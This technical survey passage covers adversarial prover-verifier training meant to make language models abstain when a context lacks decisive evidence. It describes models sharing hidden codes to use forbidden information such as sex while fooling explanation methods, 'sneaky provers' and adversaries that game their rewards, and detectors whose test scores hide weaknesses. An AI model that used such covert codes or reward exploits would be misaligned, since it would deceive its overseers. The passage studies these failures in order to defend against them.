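$$\kappa_l(z,F) = \frac{\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal D_{-l}}\left[z\subseteq x\mid x\in F^*\right]}{\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal D_l}\left[z\subseteq x\mid x\in F^*\right]}, \qquad \kappa = \max_{l}\,\max_{F}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal D_l|_{F^*}}\left[\max_{z\in F,\; z\subseteq y}\kappa_l(z,F)\right].$$

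To calculate $\kappa$, one takes the highest ratio among the patches in each picture and averages it over the pictures in $F^*$ of one class. The largest such average over any class and set of patches is $\kappa$. Here, the set of all fish and the set of all fruit both give the largest average. A particular fish appears in one out of six of the first-class pictures with fish and in the only second-class picture with fish, so $\kappa = 6$.

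With $\kappa = 6$, the theorem guarantees a precision of only 0.36, which is consistent with the true value of 0.5 but useless. Someone who wrongly assumed $\kappa = 1$ would calculate a minimum of 0.71 and trust worthless evidence.

### The assumption nobody has verified

To apply the theorem, Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ stays below a modest constant and $\alpha$ doesn't get close to zero. They acknowledge that they can't currently confirm whether a dataset's $\kappa$ is small, but they give two reasons to expect that a large $\kappa$ would do little harm. Merlin and Arthur would have to learn a code that also works on new pictures, and finding a suitable set of patches may be too hard computationally, though this second reason is a conjecture.

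They do prove that $\kappa$ can't exceed the number of different patches in one input. This limit is roughly the number of pixels if every patch has the same size and shape. If any combination of parts counts as a patch, the limit grows exponentially with the number of parts. A context of 20 sentences has more than a million subsets, so the limit is far too loose to be useful for text.

They tested the assumption on MNIST with two pairs of digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. The pictures are simple enough that the same small patch occurs in several of them, so they could estimate its precision by counting. For example, 13 pictures contained a patch that Merlin had selected from a 4, and all 13 were fours. They compared the measured precision with the theorem's bound for different mask sizes. Some versions of Merlin and Morgana were neural networks that predicted a mask, and others were optimisers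 that searched for the best mask for each picture.

The measured precision was always above the bound, as it should be if the assumption holds. The two were close for large masks but far apart for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits, and the theorem uses the worse class. A bound far below the measured value is easy to satisfy, so the results for small masks are weak support for the assumption. Results on two pairs of simple digits are also weak evidence of whether the assumption would hold for text.

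### Trying to hide "sex"

Another experiment tested whether Merlin and Arthur could secretly use forbidden information. Wäldchen and colleagues removed "relationship" and "marital status" from census records, because these fields are closely linked to sex, and then trained Arthur to accept only men's records. Merlin could reveal just one field of each record and received a penalty $\beta$ for revealing "sex".

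| Weight on soundness, $\gamma$ | Penalty, $\beta$ | What Merlin revealed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Sex | Open discrimination |
| 0 | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | Hidden discrimination |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Sex | Open discrimination |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other fields | Accuracy of 45%, close to chance |

In the second row, Merlin and Arthur again use the sea-and-sky code. Merlin's choice of field reveals the person's sex to Arthur, whatever the field contains. Morgana can break this code by sending working hours for men and education for women. Once soundness counted, Merlin had to either reveal "sex" or stop discriminating.

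When the two removed fields were available again, Merlin and Arthur still reached 71% completeness with the highest penalty, mostly by using the "relationship" field. This is consistent with the theorem, since that field does carry information about sex. The game can show which evidence a decision depends on, but people have to judge whether that evidence is acceptable.

For comparison, Wäldchen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to use the "sex" field while hiding it from six popular explanation methods. The classifiers predicted sex with over 98% accuracy, and none of the methods strongly highlighted the field.

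### From pixels to passages

Digits and census records are much smaller than the contexts a language model reads. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with some of the same authors, reports that the game is hard to optimise on the pixels of large images. Its method first converts each image into a list of recognisable concepts, and Merlin and Morgana then choose which concepts Arthur sees. For text, the equivalent would be to select sentences or passages instead of single tokens.

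Turan and colleagues also extend the theorem to more than two classes by treating each class as a contest against all the others. The assumption remains unverified, since they say neither $\kappa$ nor $\alpha$ can generally be estimated from data. Measuring precision directly requires the same selection to recur in many inputs, which rarely happens with rich data. For example, a clause from one supplier's contract may not occur in any other document. They therefore use the theorem to motivate their method and don't calculate the bound in their experiments.

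Language models raise a further problem because they can answer from memory. If Morgana hides the decisive passage and Arthur still answers correctly, ordinary soundness counts that as a success, even though nothing in the context supports the answer. Strict soundness counts only abstentions as successes on Morgana's contexts. It suits the contract case better because a correct answer without the deadline clause can only be a guess.

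## Rules for updating the context generators

Once Arthur has learned to abstain on one kind of stripped context, Morgana has to find others, and Merlin may have to send different evidence. A developer therefore needs a rule for how the context generators change during training. There are four main options:

| Rule | What changes | Signal | How often | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Nothing | Labels set in advance | Never | Building and checking the data once |
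| Masks recomputed from Arthur | The masks (there are no generator weights) | Arthur's current probabilities | Every batch or every few batches | Extra passes through Arthur |
| Selector networks | The weights of Merlin and Morgana | Gradients passed back through a frozen Arthur | Every batch, in turn with Arthur | Two more networks and less stable training |
| Language-model adversary | The weights of a model that writes text | A reward based on Arthur's responses | Usually in rounds of many updates | Generating, scoring and checking text |

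A fixed dataset gives the most control, because people can check the labels before training starts. But it stops being useful once Arthur has mastered it. If Arthur abstains in all eight responses to a contract with the evidence removed, the responses all earn the same reward and GRPO gets no learning signal from them. The dataset may also lack the kinds of missing evidence that would still mislead Arthur.

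Recomputing the masks keeps them matched to the current Arthur, with no generator weights to fall out of date. For each context, a search looks for the mask that makes the correct answer most likely, which serves as Merlin's, and the one that makes a wrong answer most likely, which serves as Morgana's. But each search starts from scratch, so it can't use patterns from earlier searches, such as payment clauses often misleading Arthur.

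A selector network can learn such a pattern from thousands of contexts and then choose a mask in a single pass, but its weights fit the version of Arthur it last trained against. A language model can also paraphrase or invent clauses, which makes it the most flexible adversary and the hardest to control.

### Why Merlin has to change too

In the previous section, Merlin switched from sea and sky to parts of a hull once Arthur stopped relying on the code. The contract example shows what happens if Merlin can't switch.

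Suppose Merlin prepares contexts from 100 contracts. In 60 it keeps the deadline clause. In the other 40, where the notice was always in time, it keeps only the clause that requires written notice. Arthur has learned to answer "in time" when it sees only that clause, so completeness is 100%. Morgana now sends the same clause from contracts where the notice was late, and Arthur wrongly answers "in time". After more training, Arthur abstains when it sees only the written-notice clause. It can't distinguish Morgana's contexts from Merlin's 40, so it abstains on those too, and completeness drops to 60%.

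If Merlin's contexts stay the same, the training data contains the same clause with conflicting targets. Arthur can either abstain and lose the 40 answers, or answer from the clause again and let Morgana win. Updating Merlin removes the conflict. Merlin then sends the deadline clause, which still leads to a correct answer, in all 100 cases, and completeness returns to 100%.

This works only if the full file contains the deadline. A fixed Merlin is also harmless if its contexts contain real evidence from the start, for example because annotators marked the deadline clause in every contract. The problem arises when a generator chooses evidence based on what currently convinces Arthur.

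In a RAG system, the part that selects documents fits the role of Merlin, and researchers already train it together with the model that answers. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026) describes a reranker that scores the retrieved documents and passes the best ones to a generator, with both trained on a reward based on the generator's response. *It Takes Two to Match* (2026) uses alternating updates for search and advertising. One language model writes keywords for queries and another writes keywords for items, and each trains with GRPO while the other side's keywords stay frozen. The item side's reward is the change in search quality that its keywords cause, so it gets no reward for results that would have been just as good without them.

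Neither system includes a Morgana. Both show that a helper can learn from the answering model's success, but the reward does not stop the pair from developing a shared code.

### Why alternating updates can go in circles

Updating both sides doesn't guarantee progress. Suppose Morgana always hides the contract's deadline clause and leaves one of two misleading cues: the written-notice clause (cue A) or a payment clause that gives the buyer thirty days (cue B). Either could lead Arthur to answer that a notice sent after 15 days was in time. Suppose also that Arthur can distrust only one cue at a time.

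| | Arthur distrusts A | Arthur distrusts B |
|---|---|---|
| Morgana leaves A | Arthur abstains | Arthur answers wrongly |
| Morgana leaves B | Arthur answers wrongly | Arthur abstains |

Let each player in turn choose the best reply to the other's last move:

1. Morgana leaves A, so Arthur learns to distrust A.
2. Morgana switches to B, which Arthur trusts.
3. Arthur learns to distrust B and trusts A again.
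4. Morgana switches back to A, and the cycle starts again.

Soundness is 100% after each of Arthur's updates and 0% after each of Morgana's. A developer who measures soundness only after Arthur's updates would always see a perfect score, even though Morgana could defeat the model with a single change.

The game does have a stable solution if the players choose at random. Suppose Morgana leaves A with probability $q$ and B otherwise. Arthur's error rate is then $1-q$ if it distrusts A and $q$ if it distrusts B. Unless $q = \tfrac12$, Arthur can get its error rate below one half by distrusting the cue Morgana leaves more often. Now suppose Arthur distrusts A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. Morgana succeeds with probability $1-p$ by leaving A and $p$ by leaving B, so it can win more than half the time unless $p = \tfrac12$. When both probabilities are one half, neither player can gain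 by changing, and each wins half the time.

Arthur's error rate also averages one half over a full cycle. But wherever training stops in the cycle, the resulting Arthur fully trusts one of the cues, so a new Morgana could mislead it every time, while no Morgana can mislead the mixed Arthur more than half the time.

One way to move towards the mixed solution is to train Arthur on contexts from earlier Morganas as well as the current one. If half the contexts contain cue A and half contain cue B, Arthur gains nothing by switching all its distrust from one cue to the other. Game theorists call the general procedure fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to all the other's past moves. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the long-run frequencies of the moves approach a stable mix.

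A language model can learn to distrust more than one cue. The two-by-two game assumes otherwise to represent forgetting, since training on B alone gives Arthur no reason to keep abstaining on A. With both cues in the data, a model with enough capacity can learn to look for the deadline itself and abstain on both. Old contexts are therefore even more useful in practice than in the game.

### Retraining on old and new adversaries

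In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier on this kind of mixture, though its task was to judge solutions to school maths problems. Depending on its prompt, a large language model acts as either a helpful prover, which writes correct solutions, or a sneaky prover, which writes wrong solutions that look right. The verifier, a smaller model, scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

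Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier starts again from its initial weights and learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its data mixes solutions from the original prover with solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. The prover also starts from its initial weights. Reinforcement learning trains it to convince the new verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role.

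Only the data mixture carries over between rounds, so a verifier can learn about tricks from earlier rounds only through that data. The drawback is having to retrain both models every round.

Kirchner and colleagues then attacked each verifier with new sneaky provers. Over five rounds, the provers generally needed more and more training steps to find a weakness. After the initial round, none of three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth of the computing power remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller still, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

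These results are consistent with the case for keeping old adversaries. The team chose the proportions of old and new solutions by checking whether robustness rose from round to round. The mixture therefore probably matters, but other parts of the method could also explain the gains.

The experiment also uncovered a shortcut that lets a verifier do well by recognising which role wrote a solution, if helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong. To test for this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to tell the two roles apart. It did so almost perfectly by the end of the first round but stayed close to chance throughout the last. They suspect that easily recognised solutions do little to make the verifier more robust.

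For example, Arthur could learn the same shortcut if Morgana's contexts were always shorter than Merlin's. The test needs adjusting for abstention training, because Merlin's contexts are supposed to contain evidence that Morgana's lack. A classifier that sees only simple features such as length and punctuation would be a fairer check.

### Who moves first

The idea of training a prover and verifier goes back to *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which also studied the order of play. In its game, a single prover always argues for "yes", so it acts like Merlin when the correct answer is yes and like Morgana when it is no. The verifier tries to answer correctly.

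Here, a move is the choice of a whole strategy, such as a neural network's weights. The player who moves first commits to a strategy knowing that the other will choose the best reply. It also matters whether the players choose before or after they see the particular case. Anil and colleagues analysed all eight combinations, assuming that a complete and sound verifier exists:

| Order of play | Outcome |
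|---|---|
| Verifier chooses first, before seeing the case | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |
| Both choose at once, before seeing the case | A complete and sound equilibrium exists, but so can bad ones |
| Prover chooses first, then the verifier, then both see the case | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
| Verifier chooses after seeing the case | The verifier can give the right answer and ignore the evidence |

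A small example shows why it is bad for the prover to go first. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the prover wants the verifier to say 1. It can either reveal the bit or always send the uninformative message "2". The prover's loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the verifier gives to 1. If the prover reveals the bit, the verifier gives 1 a probability of zero whenever the bit is 0, so the prover's average loss is infinite. If it always sends "2", the best the verifier can do is give each value a probability of one half, and the loss is

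$$-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12 = 1.$$

The prover therefore has an incentive to give no useful information, even when the bit is 1 and the truth would help it. A separate Merlin doesn't have this incentive, because it gains only when Arthur answers correctly. The problem is therefore a greater concern when one generator is used for both roles.

When both players choose at once, they can get stuck in what Anil and colleagues call a coordination problem. If Arthur abstains whatever it reads, Merlin can't gain by sending better evidence, and while Merlin sends useless contexts, Arthur can't gain by reading them. Both players would have to change at the same time. This problem can cause over-abstention, as can the rewards alone.

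Of the four update rules, recomputed masks come closest to letting the verifier go first, because the search looks for the best reply on each context after Arthur's weights are fixed. The match isn't exact, because Arthur's update treats the current masks as given and doesn't account for how the next search will change them in response. Repeating the same questions many times can also bring back the problem in the last row of the table, since Arthur may memorise the answers.

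### How fast each player should learn

Finding an equilibrium in which one player anticipates the other's reply takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues used ordinary alternating updates. In a larger version of the hidden-bit game, with 16 possible messages, they updated the verifier five times for every update of the prover. They found that the extra verifier updates made training more stable and helped prevent the verifier from ignoring the prover early on.

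Using a fast verifier differs from having the prover move first, the bad case above, though the two may seem equivalent. In the alternating version, each prover update treats the current verifier as fixed, so the prover learns to reveal a 1 because that works now. A prover that moves first also accounts for how the verifier will adapt. Anil and colleagues prove that this reverses the direction of the prover's updates and drives it towards uninformative messages. By the same reasoning, a developer can update Arthur more often than Morgana, as long as each Morgana update treats the current Arthur as fixed.

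The best ratio of verifier updates to prover updates depends on the task. In a second experiment, each picture was a 10-by-10-pixel grid containing one red or blue plus sign. The verifier could see only part of the picture, so the prover told it where to look, always claiming that the plus was blue. Here a single verifier update per prover update worked as well as several and was faster. Once the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 consecutive steps, the prover got more updates, up to 15 at a time, because a good verifier learns nothing from a prover that is too weak.

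Briefly pretraining the prover also helped. Anil and colleagues trained it for 100 steps to recognise the colour itself, which took it to about 80% accuracy. Its first messages were then likely to contain useful information, so the verifier could improve by using them. Pretraining the prover until it stopped improving made the results worse. This suggests briefly training Merlin on annotated evidence before the game begins.

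To judge the result, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, then went further and optimised each message directly. This would expose the Arthur in the two-cue game, which looks perfect until Morgana makes another move. On the picture task, the verifier rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those with optimised messages. A verifier trained only with a cooperative prover rejected none. (The published tables label these figures "precision", but the captions call them specificity, the share of false claims rejected. Specificity must be right, because a verifier that accepted everything would still have a precision of about 50% on balanced data.)

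The 99% figure comes from the best of four runs, at the point in training where the verifier performed best, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout. The networks were also tiny, so the ratios are only a starting point for tuning a language model.

### Soft masks for selectors, hard masks for Arthur

Selector networks add a technical problem. A mask either shows an item or hides it, and a small change in the network's weights usually leaves that choice the same. The gradient is then zero, so the selector doesn't learn which way to change. Turan and colleagues, whose selectors choose among recognisable concepts in an image, solve this by using different masks for the two sides:

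1. They freeze Arthur. Merlin and Morgana give every concept a continuous score, and each concept reaches Arthur at a strength set by its score. Gradients can flow back through these soft masks, so Merlin learns to reduce Arthur's loss and Morgana to increase it.
2. They turn the scores into hard masks, which keep a fixed number of top-scoring concepts and hide the rest. The number was 12 or 32, depending on the dataset.
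3. They update Arthur on the hard masks from both selectors.

Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the hard mask keeps two concepts. The soft mask also keeps the third at half strength, so Merlin may be rewarded for evidence that the hard mask will hide. Turan and colleagues report that the game takes more computation to train and is less stable than a simple classifier, and they name more stable training on hard masks as future work.

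The scheme doesn't guarantee good results by itself. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, completeness was 83.3% and soundness 99.99%. A version that selected pixels had 96.3% soundness but only 15.3% completeness. Both versions trained their selectors together with Arthur, so most of the difference probably comes from what the selectors could choose from. High soundness alone means little, as the pixel version shows, because an Arthur that nearly always abstains can achieve it.

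For documents, one could scale the numerical representation of each sentence in the same way. But a sentence at half strength is harder to interpret than a concept at half strength, and it is unlike anything a language model normally reads.

### Adversaries that write text

An adversary that writes text can't learn from gradients passed back through Arthur in the usual way, because its output is a sequence of separate words. Instead, it has to try out texts and learn from how well each one works.

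Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ATM*, trained an attacker of this kind against a model that answers from retrieved documents. The attacker, based on Mistral 7B, reads a question and a real document and writes a similar one containing false information. Its reward is the answering model's perplexity on the correct answer $a$, given the question $q$ and the false document $d'$:

$$r(q,d') = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, d')\right\},$$

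where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If the model gives the one-token answer "late" a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If a forged clause lowers the probability to 0.05, it rises to 20.

In each round, the attacker writes several false documents for each question. Zhu and colleagues train it to prefer the document with the highest perplexity over the one with the lowest. They use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without the continual sampling of online reinforcement learning and discourages the attacker from drifting far from its original version. The answering model, Llama 2 7B, then trains on a shuffled mixture of real and false documents. The loss rewards the correct answer and penalises any change in the model's probabilities from those it produces with the real documents alone.

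A different model, Mixtral 8x7B, wrote the false documents for the test. Each question came with five false documents and five retrieved ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Rounds of adversarial training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| 1 | 49.5 | 57.8 | 46.5 |
| 2 | 54.2 | 59.8 | 47.3 |
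| 3 | 53.7 | 58.2 | 47.4 |

The first two rounds improved results, and the third mostly made them slightly worse. Each round also gave the answering model more training, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from a stronger attacker.

ATM trains a model to answer correctly despite false information, not to abstain. The target is always the correct answer, which assumes that the supporting document is still in the list. If someone removed that document and kept the target, the model would learn to answer without evidence, as Joren and colleagues' model did.

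### What the adversary's reward should exclude

An adversary learns to do whatever earns it reward, which may differ from what the developer wanted. A simple rule for abstention training would label all of Morgana's contexts "abstain" and reward Morgana whenever Arthur answers. The easiest way for Morgana to earn that reward is to leave the evidence in. Arthur then gives a correct, well-supported answer, but because the context is labelled "abstain", training rewards Morgana and pushes Arthur towards over-abstention.

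Rewarding Morgana only for Arthur's wrong answers closes that loophole but leaves another. If Morgana can write text, it could change "ten working days" to "twenty", and Arthur could not detect the change. It could also leave the ten-day clause in place and add a contradictory one. Arthur should then abstain, but if the training target is still the original answer, training penalises it for abstaining.

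Two conditions prevent both problems. Let $v = 1$ if everything left in the context appears unchanged in the original, $u = 1$ if a separate check finds that the remaining text doesn't settle the question, and $w = 1$ if Arthur answers instead of abstaining, with each value 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R_{\text{Morgana}} = v\,u\,w.$$

Here is how the three rewards treat different versions of the contract, where the correct answer is "late":

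| What Morgana does | Arthur's response | Reward for any answer | Reward for wrong answers | $v\,u\,w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a sentence that repeats the deadline | "Late" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes "ten" to "twenty" | "In time" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds a contradictory clause | "In time" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves only the written-notice clause | "In time" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hides everything | Abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

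Morgana should be allowed to delete only whole sentences or passages, because deleting individual words can create a false statement. For example, deleting the last three words of "notice within ten days is not required for hidden defects" would wrongly extend the exemption to ordinary defects. Deleting a whole sentence can still leave a misleading context, such as when Morgana removes an amendment to the deadline. That context would pass a sufficiency check based only on the remaining text, so Morgana would rightly receive no reward.

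Multiplying the conditions in the formula also matters. Suppose the reward instead added 1 point for misleading Arthur and 0.5 for a valid context. An invalid context that misled him would earn 1 point, twice as much as a valid one that failed, so training would still reward Morgana for forging clauses.

Strict conditions can have side effects, though. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that gave a fixed penalty of −2 to any solution of the wrong kind, such as a correct one from the sneaky prover, and the verifier's score to all others. This stops the sneaky prover from being rewarded for correct work, much as $u$ stops Morgana from being rewarded for leaving the evidence in. But the sneaky prover learned to be wrong long before it learned to be convincing. The two roles kept recognisably different styles, and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to deceive.

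Their preferred reward compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem and role. Solutions at or below average get −1. Those above average gain the difference if they are the kind the role calls for, and lose it otherwise. A wrong solution that convinces nobody is therefore not rewarded, even for the sneaky prover. With this reward, the styles became harder to tell apart. Morgana should likewise earn little for a valid context unless it comes close to misleading Arthur.

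An adversary can also be too successful. If Arthur abstains on a context only 5% of the time, a GRPO group of eight responses has a 34% chance of containing an abstention, since $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$. About two thirds of the groups therefore contain no abstention and give Arthur no training signal. If he abstains 50% of the time, almost every group contains both abstentions and answers. *GAR*, a method for proving formal theorems, trains one model to compose problems and another to solve them, and matches the difficulty of the problems to the solver's ability. With it, one solver's success rate on a standard test rose from 22.6% to 25.8%, counting a theorem as solved if any of 32 attempts worked. A similar rule for Morgana would favour contexts that mislead Arthur about half the time.

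A program can check every proof in theorem proving, but no program can determine with certainty whether a stripped contract still answers a question. The value of $u$ therefore has to come from annotators or another model, and both make mistakes. Training will tend to push Morgana toward contexts that trigger those mistakes, because they increase its reward. If a checking model wrongly labels 2% of sufficient contexts as insufficient, a trained Morgana may produce contexts from that 2% far more often than chance would. To measure the real error rate, a developer has to check the contexts that Morgana was rewarded for, and repeat the check throughout training.

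## Experiments comparing fixed and updated generators

Updating the context generators takes extra compute and can make training less stable, so it is only worth doing if it produces a better Arthur. The direct test would be to train one Arthur on Morgana contexts computed before training and another on contexts recomputed as it learns, then compare the two. None of the abstention experiments described so far included this comparison, and neither did the preprint that applies the Merlin-Arthur game to language models.

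In that February 2026 preprint, also titled *Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu and three co-authors use a language model with 1 to 4 billion parameters as Arthur, which answers questions from a document. For each training example, a program hides one sentence at a time and records how Arthur's answer probabilities change. It then uses these changes to build Merlin's and Morgana's masks, each hiding 60% of the sentences. Arthur trains on the full document and both masked versions, and the program repeats the search with the updated Arthur for the next batch. On two of three question sets, this led to fewer wrong answers under Morgana's masks than ordinary fine-tuning did. But every Arthur trained this way had masks computed with the updated model, so the experiments did not isolate the effect of updating them.

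The closest comparison in the preprint is between two versions of a retriever, one trained on masks computed with an untrained Arthur and the other on masks computed with a trained Arthur. The results appear only as curves, without numerical values. Arthur also stayed frozen while each retriever trained, and a retriever ranks documents without having to decide whether to answer.

*Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between fixed and updated attacks through two earlier lines of work. Jia and Liang (2017) added distracting sentences to reading-comprehension passages, but only to test models that were already trained. Madry and colleagues made the attack part of training by searching for the small input changes that would most harm the model's performance. Three recent studies of language models come closer to comparing the two approaches, though none trains a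 model to abstain.

### A detector trained on false claims

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, trained a detector that reads a document and a claim and decides whether the document fully supports the claim. A generator writes unsupported claims for the detector to catch. Both start from the same base model, and each round has two stages:

1. The detector stays frozen while GRPO trains the generator. The detector judges each claim ten times. If it catches the claim in a share $r$ of those attempts, the generator earns $1-r$, or nothing if $r=0$.
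2. The generator stays frozen and writes new claims. The detector trains on these and on an equal number of supported ones, and earns 1 point for each correct verdict.

The generator receives the highest reward for a claim that the detector catches once in ten attempts. It receives no reward for a claim that the detector never catches, because such a claim may be impossible to catch or may not be false.

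To test whether updating the generator matters, Yang and colleagues ran a control in which the untrained base model wrote the false claims in both rounds, keeping the total amount of reinforcement learning the same. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter detector's average F1 score over the 11 test sets of LLM-AggreFact. F1 here combines performance on supported and unsupported claims.

| Stage | Untrained generator | Generator updated each round |
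|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| After round 1 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| After round 2 | 73.6 | 84.4 |

In the first round, the untrained generator did almost as well as the trained one. The 10.8-point gap after the second round is by far the strongest result in favour of updating in any of these studies, but it comes almost entirely from the control getting worse. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every verdict is correct, so examples that have become too easy should only stop a detector from improving, yet the control fell nine points below where it started. The drop was also uneven, with the score falling from 84.4 to 62.6 between the two rounds on one set of meeting summaries but by less than two points on two other sets.

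Wrong labels could explain such a drop. The method keeps only claims that the previous detector sometimes catches and sometimes misses, and this selection can concentrate labelling errors. Suppose a frozen generator writes 1,000 claims labelled "unsupported", of which 50 are actually supported. If the detector gives inconsistent results on 300 correctly labelled claims and all 50 mislabelled ones, 14% of the difficult claims have the wrong label. If the detector then improves until it is inconsistent on only 30 correctly labelled claims, but still on all 50 mislabelled ones, the share rises to 50 out of 80, or 63%. The published results don't show whether this happened. If it did, researchers would need to recheck the labels of the remaining difficult claims as well as update the generator.

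Yang and colleagues also ran three rounds with a 7-billion-parameter detector on another benchmark, RAGTruth. The detector's score rose from 72.9 after the first round to 73.8 and then 74.3. These runs had no control with a frozen generator, so the later gains could have come from additional training alone.

Another of their experiments tested whether a generator can earn an undeserved reward by writing a true claim, which the detector then doesn't call false. Morgana can exploit a similar flaw by leaving the evidence in. As a safeguard, a claim earns a reward only if it lacks the correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the documents. A second safeguard deducts a point for evasive responses and refusals. With both in place, 9 of the 10 claims that the team inspected by hand were unsupported. Without the check on claims, none of the 10 were, yet all 500 test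 claims earned a reward. The average reward without that check was 1.000, although the published formula allows at most 0.9, so this variant probably also dropped the rule for claims that the detector never catches. The hand-checked samples are tiny, but 0 out of 10 leaves little doubt that an unchecked generator would fill the training data with wrong labels.

This study is the closest of the three to abstention training, because the detector has to judge whether a text supports an answer. Its adversary makes the claim false but leaves the document complete, whereas Morgana removes part of the document and leaves the question unchanged.

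### Misleading hints in mathematics

Seirênes trains a single model in two roles. The adversary writes a plausible but misleading hint for a mathematics problem, and the reasoner tries to solve the problem despite it. For each problem, the model makes eight attempts without a hint, writes two hints, and makes eight attempts with each. The adversary's reward for a hint is the resulting drop in the success rate. If the model succeeds in seven of eight attempts without the hint and three of eight with it, the reward is 0.5. If it succeeds only once without the hint, the reward is at most 0.125, since the model would probably have failed anyway.

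A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 58.0% on seven benchmarks when tested without hints, up from 47.8% before training. Two ordinary reinforcement learning methods with the same training budget reached 52.1% and 53.7%. Zhang and colleagues then compared the updated adversary with two collections of hints written before training, one by the original 4-billion-parameter model and one by Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model. Both collections helped, but accuracy levelled off below the full method's. Zhang and colleagues reported these accuracies only in a graph.

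They did publish figures for how strongly the hints affected the model during training. A step counts as a strong attack if hints lowered the average success rate by more than five percentage points. Converted from percentages to counts, the results for the two halves of training are:

| Hints | Strong attacks, steps 1–103 | Strong attacks, steps 104–206 |
|---|---|---|
| Written in advance by the original model | 9 | 4 |
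| Written in advance by Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 1 |
| Written by the updated adversary | 19 | 21 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that fixed hints become less effective over time while the updated adversary's hints grow stronger. The counts support this only weakly. A rise from 19 to 21 is practically no change, and drops from 9 to 4 and from 4 to 1 could easily be chance. The clearest difference is that the updated adversary's count was already much higher in the first half. Its advantage may therefore come mostly from having learned to write better hints, and less from the fixed hints going out of date.

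Repetition may also have weakened the fixed hints. Each step used 256 problems from a pool of 6,853, so each problem came up about seven times on average, always with hints from the same collection. The model could have learned to handle those particular hints. A frozen adversary that wrote new hints each time would have separated this effect from the effect of not updating the adversary.

The hints add text but leave the problem solvable and its correct answer unchanged, so a model that abstained would lose points. The experiment is relevant to the other half of Arthur's task, to keep answering when distracting passages surround sufficient evidence. There is some evidence that this ability carries over to other material. Adding irrelevant text to three question sets outside the training data lowered the trained model's score by an average of 8.1 points, compared with 10.5 for the original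 model.

### Harder theorems

*GAR*, which pairs a problem composer with a theorem prover, compares this method with training on a fixed set of problems. The composer merges two existing problems into a harder one. Its reward rises as the prover's success rate falls, but is zero if the prover always fails. The control trains the same prover with GRPO on the existing problems, using the same sampling budget and no composer.

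The test contained 244 theorems, and the prover had 32 attempts at each. It proved 190 (77.87%) before the extra training, 189 (77.46%) after training on the fixed problems and 196 (80.33%) after GAR. The seven-theorem difference between GAR and training on the fixed problems is small, given that the attempts are random samples. The starting model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so it may have had little left to gain from ordinary problems.

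The control doesn't show what a frozen composer would have achieved, because the fixed problems were not merged, and merging two problems makes them harder even if the composer never learns anything. A separate test gives better evidence that the composer kept pace with the prover. In each of five rounds, the team sampled 50 new problems and had both the original and the current prover attempt them. The original prover's share of correct proofs fell from 29.2% in the first round to 7.7% in the last, while the current prover's stayed between 20% and 24% after the first round. This suggests that the problems got harder but the current prover could still solve some of them.

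Theorem proving has little else in common with abstention, because a harder theorem still has a proof, while a context missing its decisive evidence contains no answer, however capable Arthur becomes.

### Trained generators and current generators

In all three studies, the two sides differ in more than whether the generator is up to date:

| Study | Fixed side | Updated side | Other differences |
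|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Untrained model writes new claims each round | Generator trained again each round | Whether the generator had any training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hints written once and reused | Adversary trained throughout, with new hints | Training of the adversary, and repeated text |
| *GAR* | Existing problems | Trained composer merges problems | Merging, and training of the composer |

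None of these comparisons includes a generator that was trained well once and then frozen. Yang and colleagues could have added one by reusing the first-round generator in the second round. If that had worked as well as retraining, a developer could train one good generator without having to update it.

There is also reason to expect updates to matter less for Morgana than for these generators. A model that writes text can keep inventing new falsehoods, whereas Morgana can only select which of the document's existing sentences to hide. If a paragraph has five sentences and the mask hides three, there are only $\binom{5}{3} = 10$ possible masks, so Morgana will soon run out of new ones. With 20 passages and 12 hidden, there are 125,970, so updates could make more of a difference when contexts are long.

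The location of the decisive evidence doesn't depend on Arthur either. If the mask computed at the start hides the contract's deadline clause, it still hides that clause 200 steps later. Only the choice of misleading text to leave visible can become outdated. Arthur may be misled by the written-notice clause at first, and later only by the payment clause, which mentions thirty days.

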